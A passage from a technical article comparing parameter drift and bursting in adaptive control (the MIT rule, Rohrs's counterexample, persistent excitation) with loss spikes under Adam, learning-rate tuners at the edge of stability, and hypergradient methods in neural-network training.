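and the Routh–Hurwitz test gives stability only for k between 1 and 16.2. In the slow-gain approximation, k reaches 16.2 at about t = 1,170, when y is only 0.066. The output then starts to oscillate with growing amplitude, and the larger y becomes, the faster k rises. Because k can never fall, the loop does not recover.

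Slowing the tuner only postpones the failure. The time to failure is roughly proportional to 1/(γd²), so it becomes ten times longer if γ is ten times smaller, and a hundred times longer if the disturbance d is ten times smaller. Rohrs's counterexample, described in the next section, also combines a rising gain with neglected dynamics.

Many adaptive controllers are prone to drift. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) describes a parameter estimate that acts roughly as a gain and can only increase. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) report in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* that no earlier remedy could bring the plant to a chosen small error without drift when the designer had no bounds on the disturbance or the unknown parameters. Their controller does so for disturbances that enter the plant in the same place as the control input.

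### How a burst begins and ends

A loop that adapts its estimates of a plant's properties can recover from an instability because the estimates can move in both directions, unlike a gain that can only rise. Anderson attributes these bursts, in which the loop becomes unstable and then recovers, to inputs that vary too little. A first-order plant shows how they happen.

Let the plant be y′ = −cy + bu, with b and c unknown, and let the controller aim to bring y to a reference value r at rate p. With estimates b̂ and ĉ, it uses

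u = (p/b̂) r − Ky, where K = (p − ĉ)/b̂.

If both estimates are correct, the loop is y′ = −p(y − r), as intended. But if r stays constant for a long time, u and y become constant too, and the data then determine only the ratio b/c, which equals y/u. Every pair of estimates with b̂/ĉ = b/c fits the data perfectly. These pairs form a line, and nothing corrects movement along it, so measurement noise makes the estimates drift.

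Anywhere on that line, the actual loop is

y′ = −(bp/b̂)(y − r).

Its pole, the exponent that governs how deviations grow or decay, is −bp/b̂. As long as b̂ is positive, y settles exactly at r, so the tracking error does not reveal the drift. With b = c = 1 and p = 5, the loop changes along the line as follows.

| Estimate b̂ | Feedback gain K | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 4 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −10 |
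| 0.1 | 49 | −50 |
| −0.1 | −51 | +50 |

As b̂ falls toward zero, the loop corrects deviations faster. When b̂ crosses zero, the pole jumps from far on the stable side to far on the unstable side. In practice the loop fails before then, because the gain grows as b̂ falls. With the two lags of 0.1 from the previous example, the loop becomes unstable once K exceeds 24.2, when b̂ is still about 0.2.

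The quiet phase can be long. If noise moves b̂ in random steps of about 0.01, b̂ takes on the order of 10,000 steps to drift from 1 to 0.

Once the loop is unstable, y and u grow quickly and no longer stay in a fixed proportion. The changing signals separate the effect of b from that of c, so the estimates move back toward their correct values. The pole returns to the stable side and the output settles at r, but the signals are then constant again and the drift resumes. Anderson's earlier paper, *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), showed that several widely known identification algorithms can burst, and recommended inputs that contain many frequencies.

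### Bursts without noise

Noise is not essential. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, studies the plant

y(t+1) = θ₀y(t) + u(t) + d,

with a controller whose model leaves out the constant d. The controller uses u = −θ̂y + r, and a gradient rule with adaptation gain γ updates the estimate θ̂. The pair has a resting point at y = r and θ̂ = θ₀ + d/r. There the output is exactly right and the estimate is wrong by d/r.

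Åström's linearization gives the condition for this resting point to be stable. For positive d and r, it is

d/r < 1 − g/2, with g = γr²/(α + r²),

where α is a small constant that keeps the estimator from dividing by zero. With α = γ = 0.1, r = 1 and d = 0.9, the limit is about 0.955, so the loop is stable. Halving the reference to 0.5 raises d/r to 1.8 and makes it unstable. The MIT rule in the previous section failed when its input was too large, whereas this loop fails when its input is too small compared with what the model leaves out. Slower adaptation barely helps, since even for a vanishing γ the limit on d/r rises only to 1.

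When the resting point is unstable, the loop in Åström's simulation bursts repeatedly instead of diverging. The nonlinear dynamics bring the loop back from large excursions but cannot hold it at the resting point.

Åström also describes how bursts can occur without slow drift. Adaptation feeds sensor noise into the controller's coefficients, so they fluctuate at random. Even a linear system that is stable on average can then produce irregular bursts. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance of its output is infinite although its mean still decays to zero. A burst therefore does not prove that the inputs varied too little.

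### How much variation is enough

The condition that rules out undetectable drift is persistent excitation. Let w(t) be the vector of measured signals that multiply the unknown parameters. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a level δ > 0 such that, for every starting time t and every vector v of length 1,

∫ (w(s)·v)² ds ≥ δ, taken from s = t to s = t + T.

In other words, a parameter error in any direction must produce a measurable effect within every window of length T. The first-order plant does not meet this condition when its signals are constant. If u = y = 1, then w = (1, −1), and an equal change in b̂ and ĉ has no effect.

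Identifying n parameters takes at least n/2 sine waves of different frequencies. A plant's response to a sine wave has an amplitude and a phase, so each frequency can fix two parameters, while a constant input can fix only one. For the plant with b = c = 1, the input sin t produces an output with amplitude 0.71 that lags by an eighth of a cycle, and no other values of b and c give this response.

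*Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) applies the idea to neural-network training, starting with a linear model. That model has a unique best set of weights only if its training inputs span the input space. Otherwise, the error can reach zero while the weights are wrong or still changing.

Disturbances make the requirement stricter. Annaswamy and Fradkov report a 1986 result that all signals stay bounded if the level of excitation is large compared with the disturbance. The 1986 work also proved a partial converse, that for certain systems and disturbances, some reference signal drives an adapted parameter to minus infinity.

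To meet the condition, an operator must keep disturbing the plant just to collect data. A designer may also have little control over the inputs. A model trained on its own outputs has a comparable problem, covered in a later section, because its data become less diverse.

### A limit on every algorithm of a broad class

A better estimator cannot fully make up for missing excitation. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves this for measurements of the form y = w·θ* + d, where θ* is the true parameter vector and |d| is at most a small δ. The proof covers any algorithm that uses only past data, adjusts at a finite speed, keeps its estimates in a known bounded set containing θ*, and converges to θ* when the data are varied and noise-free.

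For every such algorithm there are inputs and disturbances that make the estimation error return, again and again, to values arbitrarily close to

(largest input) × (distance from θ* to the farthest point of the set) + δ.

The proof constructs an example of this failure, with θ₀ as the farthest point. In the quiet phase, the inputs are varied but so weak that θ₀ and θ* predict outputs within δ of each other. A disturbance equal to the difference between these predictions makes the measurements match θ₀'s predictions exactly, so the algorithm converges to θ₀. A strong input in the direction of θ₀ − θ* then produces the large error, and the cycle can repeat forever.

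Suppose one parameter has the true value 1 and the designer knows that it lies between 0 and 3. If inputs can be as large as 10 and the disturbance as large as 0.01, the worst error is 10 × 2 + 0.01, or 20.01. Reducing the disturbance to a millionth still leaves a worst error of about 20. The size of the burst depends almost entirely on how far the estimate can drift.

Tsakalis simulated this with a plant y′ = u + d and a controller u = θ₁r + θ₂y, where the correct values of θ₁ and θ₂ are 1 and −1. For 85 time units, the reference r was weak and the disturbance d was −5y, which damped the plant. θ₂ drifted toward +4, where the disturbed loop was y′ = −y + r, as desired. When the disturbance stopped and the reference became strong, the loop became close to y′ = 4y + r, which is unstable. The output burst before θ₁ and θ₂ recovered, and the bursts persisted in later cycles.

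If the true parameters change over time, bursts can occur without a disturbance. The parameters can change while the input is zero, and the error appears when a strong input returns. In the example above, the error could reach 10 × 3 = 30. This case is closer to machine learning, where the learner's response to its tuner changes during training.

The theorem describes a worst case in which the disturbance matches the input precisely, so it does not predict how often ordinary noise will cause a burst. But it shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid bursts must break one of the theorem's assumptions. An algorithm with a dead zone, for example, does not guarantee exact convergence.

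### Loss spikes in Adam

Neural-network training has a similar-looking pattern, in which the loss falls smoothly for a long time, jumps and then usually recovers. These loss spikes are common with Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. Adam contains a small tuner of its own. For each weight, it keeps two running averages of the gradient g:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

It then changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, so the effective learning rate is roughly η/√v. The second average, v, depends on the learner's gradients and sets its step size, and the resulting steps determine the next gradients.

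Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that this loop can be unstable even on the parabola ½θ². The parabola's curvature is always 1, so the instability cannot come from a change in the shape of the loss. With β₁ = 0.9, the stability limit on the effective learning rate, η/√v, is 38. As θ approaches the minimum, the gradients shrink, so v decays and η/√v rises until it reaches that limit, however small η is.

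The loss spikes because v lags behind the gradients. Each step changes v by (1 − β₂)(g² − v), so v keeps falling as long as the gradient is smaller than √v. In a run with β₂ = 0.99, the loop crossed the stability threshold at epoch 782. The gradients then began to grow, but they were still far below √v, which kept falling by about 0.5% per step. The gradients were not large enough to raise v again until epoch 845. At that rate of decay, the effective learning rate climbed another 37% over those 63 epochs. In another run, with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradients closely, and there were small oscillations but no spikes.

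Bai and colleagues divide the cycle into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, and v decays with them.
3. The effective step passes the stability threshold and the loss starts to rise.
4. The gradients become large enough to make v grow.
5. The step drops below the threshold and the loss falls again.

They proved that this sequence occurs on the parabola when Adam runs without momentum. They also proved that decreasing the learning rate as an inverse power of time, with an exponent below 1, does not keep the loop stable if β₂ is close enough to 1. During a quiet period v shrinks exponentially, so it eventually falls faster than the learning rate under any such schedule.

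Experiments on neural networks fit this account. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, v for some groups of weights shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step before each of seven spikes, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999. The loss spiked when the curvature along the gradient, rescaled by Adam's step sizes, stayed above the threshold for several steps. Bai and colleagues then trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens, and with β₂ = 0.999 its loss spiked several times. Before one spike they examined, between iterations 14,250 and 14,400, gradients in certain layers became very small and the rescaled curvature passed the threshold. Lower values of β₂ consistently made spikes less frequent. In a smaller network, raising ε to 0.1 at the onset of a spike removed the instability, because a large ε limits the effective learning rate even when v is tiny.

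Bai and colleagues' proofs cover one weight on a parabola, and most of their curvature measurements used the full dataset at every step instead of random batches. Batch noise makes the timing of spikes harder to predict. It can also keep squared gradients away from zero, so that v cannot decay as far as it does on the parabola. The curvature measurements require a lot of computation for models much larger than 200 million parameters. Bai and colleagues expect the shape of the loss and the lag in v to act together in large runs.

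### How far the comparison with bursting goes

In both cases, a quantity that sets the strength of the correction drifts slowly while the error looks small, until the drift makes the loop unstable. The large signals that follow then push the quantity back.

The comparison between Anderson's loop and Adam is an analogy that Bai and colleagues do not make, and the two problems have different causes and remedies. In Anderson's loop, the estimates drift because nothing in the data corrects them, and the remedy is more varied inputs. Adam computes v directly from the gradients and does not identify a plant. This value falls because the gradients are small, and the spike comes from the delay before it rises again. The remedy is a shorter memory or a limit on the step.

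Something closer to parameter drift happens in the last layer of a language model, which gives each possible next token a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the average logit. Plain gradient descent does not change the average of the tokens' output weights, because the gradients for all the tokens sum to zero. Adam divides each weight's gradient by √v, where v is a running average of that gradient's square. Because √v differs between weights, the scaled gradients no longer sum to zero, and the average can drift.

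*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows how this drift becomes harmful. The drift would not affect the model's predictions in exact arithmetic, but computers round to the nearest number they can represent. In the 16-bit format BF16, representable numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2, but 4 apart between 512 and 1,024. A difference of 4 between two logits makes one outcome about 55 times as likely as the other, so if logits drift that far, rounding can erase differences that matter.

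Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models for about 28 times the usual compute-optimal number of tokens. Models that stored and computed the last layer in BF16 failed first, followed by those that stored 32-bit weights but computed in BF16. Models with a fully 32-bit last layer stayed stable in all five runs, although their logits grew too. Replacing Adam with gradient descent plus momentum in the last layer largely stopped the logit growth and prevented the failures.

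These failures resemble the rising gain more than bursting, because the runs do not recover. In both cases, a drift that is harmless in the idealized model causes lasting failure because of something the model omits, a lag in one case and rounding in the other. The experiments used unusually high learning rates to provoke failures in small models, so they do not show how often such failures occur in ordinary large runs.

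### Other explanations of loss spikes

Spikes can also come from the shape of the loss alone. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, whose curved valley is steeper in some places than in others. Starting in a steep part, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.95 raises the loss tenfold within two steps. It then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just under the stability limit of 2.11. This spike occurs without Adam, while Bai's parabola produces spikes with constant curvature. Either mechanism is therefore sufficient, and these small models cannot show which one operates in a large run.

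Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, find that the parabola gives the wrong boundary between spiking and stable settings. In six small networks, 1 − β₂ was roughly proportional to 1 − β₁ along this boundary, with spikes when β₂ was too close to 1. On the parabola, 1 − β₂ grows roughly as the cube of 1 − β₁. At β₁ = 0.9, their fit for the parabola predicts no spikes when β₂ is below about 0.987, while their fit for a transformer trained on modular division puts the limit near 0.73. They attribute the difference to a loss that is flat very near its minimum but rises steeply within the length of a typical step. The cycle of decay and recovery in v remains, but the parabola overestimates how high β₂ can be without causing spikes.

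Large runs do spike at the lower β₂ that many developers now use. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a 375-billion-parameter model trained with β₂ = 0.95 and a cap on the size of each gradient. Its pretraining had 376 spikes, including those on branches that were later discarded. Half of the first-phase spikes in the final run lasted four steps or fewer. Such short spikes are consistent with a tuner that has a short memory, which should recover quickly, but a single unusual batch could also cause them.

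The learning-rate schedule also seems to matter. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model whose learning rate decayed during training. It attributes spikes to a mixture of aggressive schedules and lag in Adam's averages, and reports that the vast majority occurred in the first 40% of training. In the one *K2-Horizon* run with a decaying rate, 91% of spikes came that early, compared with 43% to 67% in the six runs that held the rate at its peak. Decay may therefore suppress late spikes in practice, even though it cannot guarantee stability on the parabola.

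*K2-Horizon* also tested whether the size of the gradient warns of a spike. It was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun. This does not rule out the mechanism of Bai and colleagues, who saw gradients shrink in particular layers, because the gradient size for the whole network may not show changes in single layers.

Difficult training data may also cause spikes. Chen and colleagues suppressed brief spikes in small models by ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss, but this slowed learning. Skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed the next ones. In the 375-billion-parameter run, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 from a nearby checkpoint spiked at almost the same place. A restart from step 196,000 passed that point without spiking, which suggests that the state of the weights and the optimizer mattered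 as well as the data. More spikes followed a few hundred steps later. More than forty restarts from step 200,500 failed to get past them, and the run did so only when engineers went back to step 200,000.

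## Behaviour of the learner that the tuner leaves out

Slow tuning and varied inputs do not guarantee stability if the tuner's model of the learner is wrong. In the earlier analysis of the MIT rule, the plant and the reference model differed only in their gains, so slow adaptation always moved θ toward the right setting. If their dynamics also differ, slow adaptation can move θ steadily away from that setting.

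### The MIT rule with the wrong dynamics

Let w_p be the response of the real plant's dynamics to the reference input, and w_m the response of the model's dynamics. When θ changes slowly, the plant's output is about k_p θ w_p, while the model's output is k_m w_m. The MIT rule, θ′ = −γ e y_m, becomes

θ′ = −γ k_m (k_p θ w_p w_m − k_m w_m²).

With positive gains, θ settles only if the average of w_p w_m over time is positive. If that average is negative, any error in θ grows exponentially. The adaptation gain γ multiplies the whole right-hand side, so a smaller γ slows the growth but cannot turn it into decay.

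For a sine-wave input, the average is half the product of the two amplitudes times the cosine of the phase difference between them. It is positive when the phases differ by less than a quarter of a cycle. If the model is correct except that it omits a delay of τ seconds, the cosine at angular frequency ω is cos ωτ. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the cosine is negative for inputs between about 2.5 and 7.5 cycles per second, whatever the plant's gain. Slower inputs give a stable loop, but θ settles at k_m/(k_p cos ωτ), which is twice the correct value when the delay is a sixth of a cycle.

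If the input contains several frequencies, their contributions to the average add up. A strong slow component can therefore outweigh a weak fast one and keep the loop stable.

### Rohrs's counterexample

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed how much the stability proofs for the MIT rule's successors depended on the model. The proofs limit the plant's delay to a quarter cycle, and real plants usually exceed that limit at high frequencies, where models are least accurate.

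In their example, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), meaning y′ = −y + 2u. The real plant also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229). This neglected part passes constant signals unchanged, and its own transients fade by a factor of e every fifteenth of a second, so leaving it out seems reasonable. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller is

u = k_r r − K y, with k_r′ = −r e and K′ = y e,

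where e is the gap between the plant's output and the model's. If the designer's model were right, k_r = 1.5 and K = 1 would match the reference model exactly, and any positive K would be stable.

The real plant's response to u is 458/(s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229). Setting s = iω turns the denominator into

(229 − 31ω²) + iω(259 − ω²).

The imaginary part is zero at ω = √259, or about 16.1 radians per second, where the real part is −7,800. At that frequency the output is an inverted copy of the input, half a cycle late, with 458/7,800 of the input's amplitude. Negative feedback inverts it again, which reinforces the oscillation. The oscillation grows once K exceeds 7,800/458, or about 17.

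Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at k_r = 1.14 and K = 0.65, well inside the stable range, and simulated several inputs. They added the disturbances below to the measured output.

| Reference input | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Oscillation and gains grew steadily, then the loop became unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
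| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seemed to settle while K drifted, then the loop became unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Output settled for a long time while K drifted, then the loop became unstable |

The gains drift because the update rule adds up products of signals. If the output contains c sin ωt and the error contains a sin(ωt + φ), their product averages ½ac cos φ. The gain moves by that amount every second while the waves last, unless they are exactly a quarter-cycle apart. A disturbance in the measured output enters both signals, so it is almost unavoidable that they share a frequency. The time to failure was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, as with the rising gain in the previous section.

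When the neglected dynamics were less damped, a smaller disturbance was enough to destabilize the loop. With 100/(s² + 8s + 100) as the neglected factor, the limit on K falls from 17 to about 4.4. A disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t then destabilized the loop in about the same time as one five times larger had before. Filtering the error did not solve the problem, because it only lowered the frequency of the input that caused instability.

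The 1983 report concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) softened this in a revised journal version with the same title, writing that engineers could consider the algorithms where they could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

### The replies

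Åström answered in a commentary printed with the 1985 article by Rohrs and colleagues. He argued that the failures seen with a constant reference came from the drift that precedes bursting, since a constant input cannot determine both of the controller's gains. A sine wave can determine both, and he argued that the neglected dynamics then cause no trouble if the wave's frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough.

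A short calculation for Rohrs's plant supports this. With two gains, the controller can match the reference model's amplitude and phase at any single frequency ω. The matching gains are

k_r = 3(259 − ω²)/458 and K = (548 + 28ω²)/458.

At 8 radians per second, K is 5.1, well below the limit of 17. At 16.1, K is 17.0 and k_r is zero, so the gains that match the model at that frequency are at the stability limit. Above 16.1, matching the model requires an unstable loop. The sinusoidal failure therefore came from an input with most of its energy at frequencies where the model was badly wrong.

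Rohrs and colleagues accepted part of this in 1985 but pointed out that their destabilizing sine waves already met the usual excitation condition. Excitation helps only if it is strong at frequencies where the model is accurate, and a designer may not be free to choose the inputs. Following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data", Åström suggested monitoring the signals and, when they are unsuitable, either adding test signals or switching off adaptation.

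Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, but treats it as one of several failures that can be explained and remedied. One of the simulations stayed stable with the same plant and update rule, so the results do not justify rejecting every adaptive controller. They show that a stability proof for the designer's model is weak evidence that the real loop is stable unless the designer also knows where that model fails.

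### Learning-rate tuners that win steps and lose runs

A learning-rate tuner also relies on a model of the learner. The line search measures the loss along the next step and treats the loss surface as given. Roulet and colleagues compared it with a greedy tuner, which fits a parabola to the loss along the gradient g and moves to the parabola's lowest point. If H is the loss's second-derivative matrix, the greedy learning rate is

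η = ‖g‖² / (gᵀHg),

which is 1 divided by the curvature along the gradient.

The experiments used several image classifiers and a small language model, trained on reduced datasets, such as 4,096 images, with all the data used at every step. This full-batch training has no sampling noise, and both tuners should do well in it according to classical theory, but both did worse than a well-chosen constant learning rate. The line search was sometimes ahead early on but then stalled.

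The tuners' learning rates fell by three orders of magnitude, even though the line search always began with a guess above the previous rate. Meanwhile the sharpness rose, and its product with the learning rate stayed just below the stability limit of 2. The gradients grew less than tenfold, far too little to offset the lower learning rates, so training slowed.

In tests averaged over ten starting points, the greedy tuner's steps produced a larger immediate drop in the loss than steps twice as long would have, throughout training. But the longer steps gave better results over whole runs. On simple linear models, by contrast, both classical tuners worked well.

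Hypergradient descent, covered earlier, performed about as well as a tuned constant rate, but the sharpness rose slowly and steadily there too.

### How the tuners remove the limit on sharpness

With a constant learning rate, as described earlier, swings along the steepest direction usually keep the sharpness near the stability limit. Roulet and colleagues explain this with a two-variable model by Damian, Nichani and Lee. Let x be the learner's position along the steepest direction, measured from the bottom of the valley, and let λ be the sharpness. Then

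x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ(t)) x(t)

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(a − b x(t)²).

The constant a is the rate at which ordinary descent increases sharpness, and b is how strongly the swings reduce it. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) traces that reduction to third-order terms in the loss.

With a fixed η, x and the sharpness λ regulate each other. While ηλ is below 2, x shrinks and λ rises (progressive sharpening). Once ηλ passes 2, x grows, and when x² exceeds a/b, λ falls.

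This cycle, called self-stabilization, depends on the learning rate sometimes being too large for the current curvature, which a line search prevents. *On the Interplay Between Stepsize Tuning and Progressive Sharpening* (Roulet, Agarwala and Pedregosa, 2023) shows that on a parabola the line search accepts a rate only if ηλ ≤ 2(1 − c), where c is the required fraction of the predicted decrease. With the usual c of 0.0001, ηλ can be at most 1.9998. The search also shrinks rejected rates in steps of 20%, so the rate it accepts may be well below the largest one allowed.

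Suppose a tuner always holds ηλ at 1.9. Each step then multiplies x by −0.9, so the swings die out and bx² vanishes. The sharpness equation becomes

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + 1.9a/λ(t).

Every term added is positive, so the sharpness grows forever, approximately as the square root of λ(0)² + 3.8at, and the learning rate, 1.9/λ, therefore falls toward zero.

For example, let a = 1 and let the sharpness start at 10. The tuner begins with a learning rate of 0.19, almost twice a fixed rate of 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the sharpness is about 195 and the tuner's rate is below 0.01. In directions where the surface is nearly flat, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates. The tuner's sum is larger for only the first 180 steps, and by step 10,000 it is about 185, against 1,000 for the fixed rate.

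The comparison assumes that the fixed-rate run stays stable, but the two equations alone do not guarantee this. Near their balance point, the swings grow by about aη² per step, or 1% in this example. Roulet and colleagues note that real networks also have higher-order effects that tend to damp the swings.

### Keeping the learning rate at the edge

Roulet and colleagues then built a tuner that preserves this feedback, Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning (CDAT). For gradient descent, it uses

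η = σ‖g‖² / |gᵀHg|.

Setting σ = 1 gives the greedy rule. With σ = 2, the step is the longest one that the fitted parabola predicts will not raise the loss. The curvature along the gradient is a weighted average of the curvatures in all directions, so it cannot exceed the sharpness λ. When σ = 2 and the curvature along the gradient is positive, the step size η is therefore at least 2/λ, and oscillations in the direction of greatest curvature do not die out.

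When the gradient points mostly along flatter directions, η can be well above 2/λ. If the curvatures are 20 and 1 and the squared gradient is split equally between the two directions, the average curvature is 10.5, so CDAT sets the rate to 0.19, almost twice the limit for the steep direction. The steep direction's share of the gradient then grows, which raises the measured curvature and lowers the next rate.

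In full-batch training, σ = 2 matched or beat a tuned constant rate and always beat the greedy rule. A slightly larger value, 2.0625, did better in all but one of the main tests, while 2.5 generally led to divergence. The learning rate usually rose early in training, as in the warm-up that engineers often schedule by hand. Sharpness declined slightly in the runs where Roulet and colleagues tracked it.

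Setting the learning rate η to 2 divided by the exact sharpness worked poorly, because this does not account for how closely the gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature. Schedules fixed in advance could still beat CDAT, and CDAT's advantage faded with strong weight decay. The simplified theory predicts runaway sharpening for σ below 2 and divergence for σ above 2, but CDAT worked in practice with several values on both sides.

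### Random batches change the measurement

The results are less clear when each training step uses a small random batch, as it does for most neural networks. The best σ fell as the batches became smaller, and at some batch sizes the greedy setting beat σ = 2. CDAT often did no better than a tuned constant rate or a schedule. Averaging its curvature measurements over time made the best setting less sensitive to batch size.

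In the 2023 experiments, the line search's performance depended heavily on batch size. With batches of 4,096 images, it behaved as in full-batch training, with rising sharpness and shrinking steps. With 1,024, it trained a simple network well. With 256, it often chose the largest learning rate allowed and did much worse than a fixed rate. A step that looks acceptable on one batch is often too long for the whole dataset. At medium batch sizes, this error can offset the line search's usual tendency to take short steps, which may explain why earlier researchers reported good results.

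The stability limit also depends on the batches. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites evidence that the relevant curvature is batch sharpness, measured for each batch along that batch's own gradient, instead of the sharpness of the full loss. A tuner that accurately measures the sharpness of the full loss could therefore still aim at the wrong limit.

### Later tests of the explanation

Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, repeated the full-batch comparison on 5,000 images and again saw rising sharpness and falling learning rates under an ordinary line search. They then changed the acceptance test to compare the new loss with an average of past losses, which lets the loss rise temporarily, and doubled the learning rate as long as the test allowed. With these changes, training ran at or above the stability limit from the start. They proved that the gradient goes to zero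 if the loss is smooth enough and its starting level set is bounded. CDAT has no such guarantee at σ = 2 or above.

This tuner sometimes failed in the opposite way, by making the surface too flat. For a squared-error loss with K classes, the sharpness cannot fall below 2/K if the last layer has a bias term. Some runs reached exactly that minimum within 100 steps and then stayed at chance accuracy, with over 95% of the units in at least one layer outputting almost zero. Keeping the learning rate below K avoided this and often gave better test accuracy than CDAT. Galli and colleagues caution that these datasets were small.

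A tuner can also stop before its feedback does harm. Ashmitha R and Frochte (2026), in *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking*, saw the same rise in sharpness under a line search, and used the search only to put a ceiling on Adam's learning rate. They measured an acceptable step once before training and nine more times in the first 50 steps, then fixed the ceiling at twice the smallest step measured. On one image task, Adam without a ceiling diverged at rates of 0.1 or more, while a ceiling based on a single measurement before training prevented divergence at rates up to 3.0. The version with repeated measurements still diverged in 2 of 54 runs across nine architectures. Controllers that adjusted the rate throughout training added no robust benefit. A capped run on a text task avoided divergence but stayed at chance accuracy.

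The surface also responds to the learning rate in much larger models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, estimated curvature by finding the smallest step that raises the loss, which usually takes five or six evaluations. In small language models, sharpness fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed level while the rate was constant and rose as the rate decayed. In saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, their measure fell early and then rose for the rest of training, as the learning rate declined. These observations fit the feedback account, but nobody varied the larger model's learning rate to test it.

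*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports such an intervention in language models with 22 million and 130 million parameters, trained with Muon, a newer optimizer. Partway through training, the experimenters split each run into branches with half, the same or double the learning rate. Doubling the rate put the next step in the range where the loss rises, so a tuner that judged single steps would have rejected the change. The curvature measure then moved back toward its earlier value, and the doubled-rate branch ended with the lower validation loss.

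A greedy tuner can also lose for reasons other than rising sharpness. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) cites proofs that gradient descent can converge faster on some convex problems if it sometimes takes steps that raise the loss. On those problems, short-term caution can slow convergence even if the loss function does not respond to the tuner. In neural networks, the shrinking learning rate adds to the delay.

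### A tuner built for a fixed surface

Rohrs's controller and the line search both rely on a simplified model of the system they adjust. The controller's model omits a fast part of the plant, and the line search's model omits the effect of the current learning rate on later curvature. In both cases, the adjustments bring out the omitted behaviour. This parallel is an analogy rather than a proven result, and Roulet and colleagues do not discuss Rohrs's example, although they suggest using control theory methods to design better tuners.

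Rohrs's loop also fails more severely, by becoming unstable, while the line search keeps reducing the loss and only slows training. The neglected dynamics can destabilize the controller, but the neglected feedback in a neural network is useful, and the tuner does harm by suppressing it. With an unmodeled delay, slowing the MIT rule only postpones divergence, whereas slowing a learning-rate tuner to a complete stop leaves the learning rate constant, which lets the sharpness regulate itself.

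## Gradients taken through a whole training run

A line search does not account for how its choice of learning rate affects the curvature later in training. A tuner can account for these delayed effects by following the hypergradient, the derivative of the training outcome with respect to the settings it controls. The two main ways of computing the hypergradient rely on different assumptions, and both can give badly wrong answers.

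### The implicit formula

In the bilevel form introduced earlier, the tuner sets v, the learner minimizes an inner loss ℓ(v, θ), and f measures the outcome at the minimizer θ*(v). By the chain rule, the hypergradient is

∇Φ(v) = ∂f/∂v + (dθ*/dv)ᵀ ∂f/∂θ.

The difficult part is dθ*/dv, the response of the trained weights to the setting. At a minimum, the slope ∂ℓ/∂θ is zero, and it must stay zero as v changes and θ* moves with it. Differentiating that condition gives

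dθ*/dv = −H⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂v,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the weights. The formula uses only the final weights, so it does not matter how the learner reached them.

The formula is correct only if the inner loss is smooth, the learner has reached its minimum, and the matrix H has an inverse, which rules out perfectly flat directions. In *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)*, Sanu, Aragón and Bessa (2026) tune software that designs mechanical structures and describe the errors that arise when these conditions hold only roughly. Stopping the inner training early causes one error, and solving the linear system approximately causes another, which grows when H is badly conditioned. The formula also cannot tune a learning rate, a momentum setting or a starting point, because these change the path to the minimum but not the condition that defines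 it.

For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so programs never invert it directly. Most solve the linear system step by step, using products of H with vectors. Kong and colleagues avoid this extra stage when the inner loss is a negative log-likelihood by replacing H with a running average built from gradients that training already computes. This average approaches H as the learner nears its minimum.

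### Differentiating the steps themselves

The alternative, called unrolling, treats k training steps as one long formula and applies the chain rule to all of it. For gradient descent with learning rate η, the response D(t) = dθ(t)/dv follows

D(t+1) = (I − ηH) D(t) − η ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂v,

with the second derivatives taken at the current weights. Unrolling needs every step to be differentiable. It then gives the exact response of the weights after k steps, whether or not the learner has converged, and it can handle learning rates and starting points. It gives the response of fully trained weights only if the run comes close to converging and the repeated factor I − ηH shrinks old errors.

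One weight is enough to compare the methods. Let ℓ = ½λ(θ − v)², so the best weight is v and its true response to changes in v is 1. The implicit formula gives λ/λ = 1. Unrolling k steps from a fixed start gives 1 − (1 − ηλ)^k.

| ηλ | Steps k | Unrolled response (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.65 |
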